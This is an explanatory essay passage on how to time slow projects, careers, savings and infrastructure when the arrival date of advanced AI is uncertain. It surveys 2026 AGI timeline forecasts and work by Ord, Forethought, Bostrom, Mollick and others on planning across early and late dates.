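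The chance of finishing before new tools arrive rises as the work goes on. If none have appeared after 15 years, that chance has risen to 46%, and each year gained now requires only about 1.2 units of further spending. It may therefore be well worth finishing the project at that point, even if it wasn't worth starting.

Most real projects differ from this one in ways that favour starting. The table changes one feature at a time and ignores interest.

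| Version of the project | Expected net cost | Cost per year gained |
|---|---|---|
| Useless until finished | 15.7 | 3.7 |
| First ten years cost 0.2 a year, the other twenty 1.4 | 12.4 | 2.9 |
| Half the work stays useful if new tools arrive | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| Each year of work brings a benefit of 0.6 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

Interim benefits do the most to justify starting before better tools arrive. A health study that follows people for 30 years and publishes results every few years will have repaid part of its cost by the time better methods appear, whereas a tunnel is useless until it is finished. If each year of work is worth at least what it costs, the chance of new tools is no reason to delay.

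Doing the cheap work first helps, even though the project still costs 30 units if it runs to the end. Surveys, designs and permits often take years and cost little compared with construction, so there is a good chance that you will know you don't have to pay for construction before it is due to start.

More of the work stays useful if the project can change its tools halfway. A starship can't collect a new engine from Earth, but a reader of One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* pointed out that AI projects can usually switch to a new model when it appears. A team that has already started can then use the new model with its own data, tests and knowledge of the problem. The reader thought the lesson might be to stay ready for new tools rather than wait for them.

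Waiting can also destroy the material a project depends on. Suppose linguists want to record a language whose last speakers are old, and 5% of them die each year. If the chance of powerful new tools arriving is also 5% a year, then on average about half the speakers will be dead when the tools arrive. Better software may get more out of existing recordings, but it can't recover what nobody recorded. The linguists should therefore make the recordings now and leave the analysis for later.

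*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies similar reasoning to the decision to build superintelligence itself. It compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering risky surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Refusing the operation isn't safe, because the untreated disease may also be fatal. The surgery comparison works for people who are already ill or old, but it is weaker for humanity as a whole, which could survive a delay that many people alive today would not.

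### Pilot early, commit late

Businesses already face a small version of this problem with AI. They can install today's systems now, wait for better ones, or run a small trial first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares these choices using a real-options model. A real option is the chance to invest later without an obligation to. It has value because you can see how things turn out and decline to invest if they turn out badly.

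In the model, a firm chooses at the first of two dates whether to install AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Its yearly gain from AI is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the tools, with today's quality set at 1. A full installation costs 2 units and earns money immediately, but it may capture only part of later improvements because the firm has built its work around the old tools. A pilot costs 0.12 units, earns nothing at first and raises the firm's skill. After a pilot or a wait, the firm sees how good the new tools are and installs them only if that is profitable.

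Suppose the firm's skill starts at 0.8 and rises to 1 if it installs the system now. It expects tools of quality 1.8 at the second date, and its installation captures a fifth of the improvement. Later income counts at 95% of its value. Installing now is then worth

0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ −0.10.

The table gives this and other results from the paper.

| Expected quality of later tools | Share of improvement captured | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
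|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Expecting better tools raises the value of every option the firm has, but it raises the value of installing a rigid system much less than that of running a pilot. Faster progress can therefore be a good reason to delay the main investment. If the system is easy to upgrade, investing now becomes the better choice, because the firm can earn money immediately and still benefit from most of the later progress. Greater uncertainty about the tools also favours waiting and piloting, since the firm can still turn down a disappointing system if it hasn't already paid for it.

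The case for a pilot depends on how much it teaches. In Tewari's example a pilot raises the firm's skill by 0.4, twice as much as a full installation, although he says elsewhere that full use may teach more. If the pilot adds only 0.2, the same as a full installation, its value in the first row falls to about −0.05, and waiting becomes the best choice. In the third row its value falls to about 0.33, but the pilot is still the best of the three choices.

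Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and he describes his numbers as illustrations, not estimates. His advice on what to learn from a pilot is still sensible. Knowing where the data are, which cases need human judgment and how to measure good work will probably remain useful with the next model, but polishing a demonstration around one model's quirks probably won't.

Tewari's model is less likely to hold in a singularity than under ordinary progress. It multiplies skill by tool quality, so better tools always make a firm's own skill more valuable, and it assumes that a firm can't acquire this skill just by waiting for better tools. A superintelligent system might supply the skill too, and then people would no longer need what they learned in the pilot. In a long project, this is a reason to prefer early work that also has another use, such as making records that nobody could make later.

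### Waiting as an excuse

When GPT-4 was still the best model, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school applied the wait calculation to two of his own projects and wrote of both, "We could have waited." The first was a game, made with the game designer Justin Gary, that leads teams through the process of inventing something. A team often came up with a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. While Mollick and Gary were discussing an improved version, GPT-4 turned out to be better than most people at producing ideas, so Mollick instead set up a chatbot that lists a few dozen in a couple of minutes. The second project was nearly a decade of work on games and software for teaching business skills. By then, he could do much of what that software did by giving a chatbot written instructions.

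He suggests asking how long a project will realistically take, how much better AI could be by then, and whether that would save more time than waiting would lose. It also matters whether AI will do the whole project or change what it is for. These questions cover the terms of Kennedy's equation without the numbers, and the growth rate is again the term nobody knows.

But One Useful Thing also warns against taking the answer too seriously. Mollick could get AI to build a teaching game only because he had spent years learning to build one himself. If he had waited, he might not have known what to ask for. Waiting can also become a habit, since there is always a better model on the way, and it means missing the pleasure of doing the work. Progress might also stop. Mollick says he wouldn't let a wait calculation keep him from doing anything he wanted to do.

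The danger of endless delay is greater if tools improve in a jump than if they improve smoothly. Kennedy's calculation gives a date to start, and someone who repeats it ten years later with the same growth rate finds that the date is ten years closer. If a jump has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, the expected wait never gets shorter. If that chance justifies waiting this year, it will also justify waiting next year, and you will never start unless the new tools come. Tewari wants firms to state in advance what result would turn a pilot into a full installation and what result would end it. Someone who decides to wait could likewise write down how long they will wait for the new tools before starting without them.

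## Planning when the date is unknown

Anyone who sets a limit on how long to wait for new tools needs some idea of when they might arrive. In late 2026, informed forecasts ranged from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, partly because the forecasters disagreed and partly because they were predicting different events.

### What each forecast dates

Google DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis give dates for different kinds of AGI. Legg's date is for what he calls minimal AGI, which, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which could also devise new scientific theories and compose symphonies, three to six years later. Hassabis's date is for something closer to full AGI. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind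 Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's full AGI would come between 2030 and 2033, later than Hassabis expects his, even though Legg's forecast sounds earlier.

The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also forecast when AI will be able to do all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

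*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as the person. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists.

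On the forecasting platform Metaculus, anyone can predict when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, the system must also have some robotic skills. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page gives the median forecast as it stood on 15 March 2026. Ord's date is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. Legg's 65% comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

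| Who, and when in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus, March | First general AI system | Median September 2032 |
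| Ord | AI that could take over and doubles the pace of progress | Median 2038 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts, April–May | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two medians assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the experts' overall forecast is roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts also answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and most of the year's results in mathematics.

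A median date does not show how uncertain a forecast is. An older snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032, but only half the probability lay between November 2027 and December 2041.

Sceptics think the early dates rest on the wrong measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the length of task that AI can supposedly complete 80% of the time with results from inside AI companies. The length is about nine minutes at Google, and about 16 at OpenAI after he adjusts it for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By these figures, extrapolations from public tests are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

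A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If AI's real task length doubled every three months, the gap would push the forecast dates back by only 15 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October. If each doubling takes a year, the delay is five years and growing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the gap between clean tests and messy work as one of the biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. One of the best attempts to measure it uses a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

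The forecasters' records somewhat favour the early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. This is a reason to give the survey's late dates less weight, though good predictions about AI models over eighteen months are little evidence of who is right about 2045.

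### Acting on the whole distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that everyone should have a broad timeline, meaning a probability distribution that covers both early and late dates, and that most people should stop trying to work out which camp is right. He thinks too many well-informed people from different fields disagree for anyone to be confident that their own group sees the matter best. His own distribution gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

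Forecasters are often unsure of the date themselves. When Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts peaked in 2028, yet it gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. Ord divides this distribution by American presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have had about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

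Kokotajlo's group has since moved to much earlier dates, but the way it got there supports Ord, because it shows that people who study timelines full-time can still be badly surprised within a few months. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

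Ord warns against two reactions to this much uncertainty. One is to believe whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably clear only when it is too late for anything but crude responses.

Ord would spread work across early and late dates for transformative AI. He thinks governments and universities should do much more to prepare for an early date, when the world is least ready. People who already work on AI risk may instead neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field. Ord once doubted that he had time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within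 five years, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

The same reasoning gives a rule for any slow project. Let p be the chance that AI arrives before the project pays off and makes it worthless. The project beats the best quick alternative if its payoff is more than

1 / (1 − p)

times as large. At Ord's 20%, it has to be only 1.25 times as large. At 90%, it has to be ten times as large. Someone who trusts Ord and a 90% forecaster equally has a p of 55%, so 2.2 times is enough. Ord adds that work on AI risk done now is worth extra because few people are doing it yet, which raises the bar for slow projects in that field. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for all this.

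A late date would also mean a different world. *Broad Timelines* suggests that by 2035 a burst bubble may have eliminated today's leading AI companies, China may make the best chips, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters want. Plans that depend on particular officials or companies should therefore get less weight. Ord also advises against public claims that would discredit the people who make them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

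### Planning for the next three years

Some people who work on AI safety plan as if AGI were at most three years away. They drop degrees and jobs that are mainly stepping stones and try to get the job they ultimately want right away. They also drop research that AI companies couldn't use in time and anything that AGI could do just as well later. A few want almost everyone to work on persuading AI companies or American governments to slow down within six to twelve months.

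Several prominent people now support this urgency. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who helped invent a standard way of training chatbots, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two. He thinks developers should probably slow down now. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

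Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that most of the AI safety community puts the extreme risks a few years away, and that those who expect them within months are outliers. The community is also small. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who has voiced similar alarm, and much of the recent change in opinion goes back to one METR report. The people raising the alarm may therefore hold fewer independent opinions than Ord's argument from disagreement suggests.

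Planning only for a near date is also risky because the date could be delayed. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody slows AI down, so a successful campaign for a pause would make the forecasts wrong. Society would then have extra years, but too few people would have started projects that need them, such as new research fields or the reprogenetics that Benson-Tilsen wants to fund. Zvi sets a better standard in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where a plan is bad if it either presumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027 or has no fallback in case nothing does.

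### Where effort counts most

Someone who expects AI to fully automate AI research soon might still do more good by preparing for it to happen later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes a date's probability from its leverage, meaning how much difference a person's work would make if that date were right. It compares worlds in which full automation happens by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

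For work against an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future it protects. Forethought estimates that this future is worth 30–50% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, because a slower transition makes it less likely that a few people seize control. The 2035 future is also worth 55–90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because Forethought expects authoritarian countries to have more influence by then. So if you could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world, you would have to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world for 2027 to be the better target.

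Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well meet that condition, since there is little time to train anyone else. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year, and a fund can grow if there is more time. A movement that grows by 10–25% a year, as effective altruism has, would be two to six times as large after eight years. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, the best target is probably more than ten years away, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if the date is that late.

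Forethought calls this a rough note, and the values it assigns to whole futures are guesses that a reader with different politics would change. The decision also depends on how likely each date is. If you think 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, your work has to count for more than twice as much in 2035 to justify planning for that date. November's evidence made the early date more likely without changing how much work would count at each date, so it should have changed only some people's plans.

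### Planning for no singularity

In 2007 Vinge gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* to the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years. He thought a singularity would make long-term planning impractical almost by definition, so plans for more than about fifty years ahead matter most if it never happens.

Vernor Vinge imagined that software would go on disappointing people until they gave up on thinking machines, and he described three possible futures. In the first, the great powers return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and eventually fight. In the second, prosperity rises slowly through a long golden age. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He wanted people to prevent nuclear war, keep records that could help survivors rebuild, and eventually found settlements in space that could survive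 without Earth. Preventing nuclear war is just as valuable if a singularity does come, and the records cost little to keep even if they are never needed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the opposite assumption, that far more capable minds are coming, and ask which problems people can leave to them. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could reasonably let it work out how best to build in another solar system. But people can't wait for it to handle problems that arise before then, such as a group using AI to seize power or make a biological weapon. They also can't defer problems where the chance to act runs out. For example, countries might agree to share the gains from AI while nobody knows who will lead, but refuse once the leader is known.

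Deferring a task is safe only if the capable minds arrive and people can trust them. In Vinge's futures the minds never arrive, and nobody does the work left for them. Before putting a task off, a planner should also ask how bad it would be if it were still undone in fifty years. People could easily wait that long to work out how to build in another solar system, but they would need to secure a decaying chemical store sooner.

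### Choosing the date

Planners usually treat the date as something that happens to them, but governments and AI companies can partly choose it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks which date would be best for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everybody at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

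(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life instead, the limit drops to 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting might be better still if safety research lowers x, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the model. Leaving out some small terms, it pays to wait while x falls by more than

2.5% × (1 − x)

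a year. At a risk of 20%, that is two percentage points a year. Very fast safety research therefore leads to a short wait because it soon reaches the point where little risk is left to remove. Very slow research also leads to a short wait, because the delay buys so little. The longest waits come in between, and in most cases they last less than ten years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore often recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can run safety tests, the best plan is to base the launch date on the results, launching soon if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

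His results depend heavily on whose lives count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worth it for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Time preference also matters, because someone who cares less about distant years has less reason to gamble on centuries of extra life and so should usually wait longer. But if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, impatience becomes a reason to hurry. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable, so no single date is best for everyone.

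### Research programmes

A research programme that runs from 2027 to 2057 has about an even chance of finishing before AGI according to the experts' forecast, and almost none according to the AI Futures Project's. Either way, the programme should start with measurements that nobody can make later, such as recordings of a dying language. Careful notes on how the instruments worked should also stay useful, since a better analyst can use them.

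The risk is in the later stages, such as a custom machine due in 2045 or an analysis method that takes fifteen years to develop. A funder can approve these in steps. Staffing is harder to plan, because if a programme delays hiring until the 2040s, nobody may know how to run it.

### Training for a career

Training usually costs money early and pays it back over decades. Suppose a qualification brings extra pay every working year until AI makes it worthless, and the chance of that is the same each year. The table gives the expected number of years of extra pay for someone who starts training now.

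| Yearly chance that the extra pay ends | Four years of training, then 40 of work | Twelve years of training, then 32 of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 32 |
| 2% | 25.6 | 18.7 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 2.7 |

At 5% a year, a four-year course that pays for itself within ten years of work is still a good investment, but twelve years of unpaid study with the same payback is not. Surgeons' training includes years of paid, useful work, so it is much safer than the last column suggests. Licensing rules may also protect a profession for years after AI could do the job.

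Being able to judge whether work is good, learn new methods and get on with colleagues should be useful until AI can do everything. Learning a narrow procedure that will be useful only in the 2040s is a bet on slow progress. Leaving university for a job at an AI company is a bet that the boom will last, since the person may need the degree if it ends.

### Retirement saving

Some people who expect AGI soon wonder whether to save for retirement at all. For most people, the sensible course is to go on saving, perhaps a little less, and to avoid depending on any single outcome. They won't need savings if AI makes everyone rich or kills them, but if they stop saving and neither happens by the time they are 70, they will be poor and unable to repair the mistake. Savings would matter even more than they do now if AI produced enormous wealth but wages collapsed and most of the wealth went to people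 who own shares or land.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that bond markets contain a forecast of AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. So do people who expect to die. Both should push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In the standard model,

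r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their own spending, γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal, and δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth it is 11%, and a 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five points more. The economists concluded in 2023 that long-term rates were far too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon.

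Critics reply that investors may not have thought about transformative AI, and that those who have can gain little from betting on it, because the bet pays when everyone is rich or about to die. They add that workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas rising hopes of explosive growth should push yields up. Interest rates are therefore some evidence of what investors expect for their own spending, but a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

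The argument is more useful as a warning about risk. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 2% to 5%, the bond loses about 58% of its value. A retirement fund full of such bonds therefore depends heavily on growth staying ordinary. A fund holding only AI companies depends on today's leaders staying ahead, and Forethought expects them to be more likely to lose their lead if AGI comes late. A broad mix of shares and shorter bonds will never be the best choice in hindsight, but it doesn't require predicting when AGI will arrive.

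### Power and transport

Electricity is one of the safer long investments. Households will need it even if AI falls short of expectations, and if AI succeeds, data centres will need it too. Automated factories would need far more. Strong transmission lines and good connections between regions are useful whichever kind of power station turns out to be cheapest. A power station built for one data centre, with no line to anybody else, is a riskier investment because it depends on that customer.

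Transport depends more on how people live. A new commuter railway may need forty years of passengers to repay its cost, and those passengers must still have jobs to travel to. Repairing a busy bridge repays its cost much sooner. For larger schemes, a city can protect the route now, build the section that is useful by itself, and leave room for vehicles that don't exist yet.

Interest rates affect both. A benefit of 100 that arrives in 40 years is worth about 31 today at a rate of 3%, but only 7 at a rate of 7%. If Chow and his co-authors are right that expecting rapid growth raises interest rates, slow projects would become harder to finance just as the need for power grew. That is another reason to get permits and designs ready early.

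### Nuclear waste

Nuclear waste will remain hazardous beyond every forecast date for the singularity. Finland designed its Onkalo repository, more than 400 metres down in bedrock, to isolate spent fuel for about 100,000 years without anyone looking after it. A superintelligence might find a better solution within that time, perhaps within a decade, which is a reason to consider keeping the waste in guarded surface stores until then.

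Some waiting is reasonable in any case, because spent fuel gives off less heat as it ages and becomes easier to bury. But a surface store is safe only while people guard and repair it, and in Vinge's cycle of collapse and recovery they would fail to do so. Deep burial works in that future and in a long golden age. It also gives up very little if better methods come, because a far more capable civilisation could presumably dig the waste up again. French law already requires that deep disposal remain reversible for at least a century. Leaving waste on the surface indefinitely depends on a country's institutions lasting until better methods arrive.

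### Whether planning past the threshold is pointless

If nobody can foresee anything beyond the threshold, plans that reach beyond it may seem a waste of effort. But they still pay off if the threshold comes late or never. Suppose a project costs C and brings a benefit B if no threshold arrives first, and let p be the chance that one does. If people really know nothing about what follows, the project seems as likely to help as to harm in that case, and the two cancel out. It is then worth doing when

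(1 − p) × B > C.

A project whose benefit is three times its cost is worth starting unless the chance of a threshold is above two thirds. Complete ignorance about life after the threshold reduces a plan's value, but not to zero.

People can still predict some things. Anyone who knows that Deep Blue will beat them can plan for losing without foreseeing its moves. Similarly, planners can count on plutonium staying radioactive whoever is in charge, and on the only recording of an extinct language remaining irreplaceable. Predictions about wages, property law or which skills will earn respect in 2100 are much less reliable, because those outcomes depend on what people or their successors choose.

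The objection counts against plans that fix too many details. A founder who leaves money for medical research in 2150 and specifies the diseases, laboratories and salaries is relying on many things that a singularity could change. Stating the purpose and letting the trustees choose the means would greatly reduce that reliance, but the plan could still fail because there may be no diseases left to study.
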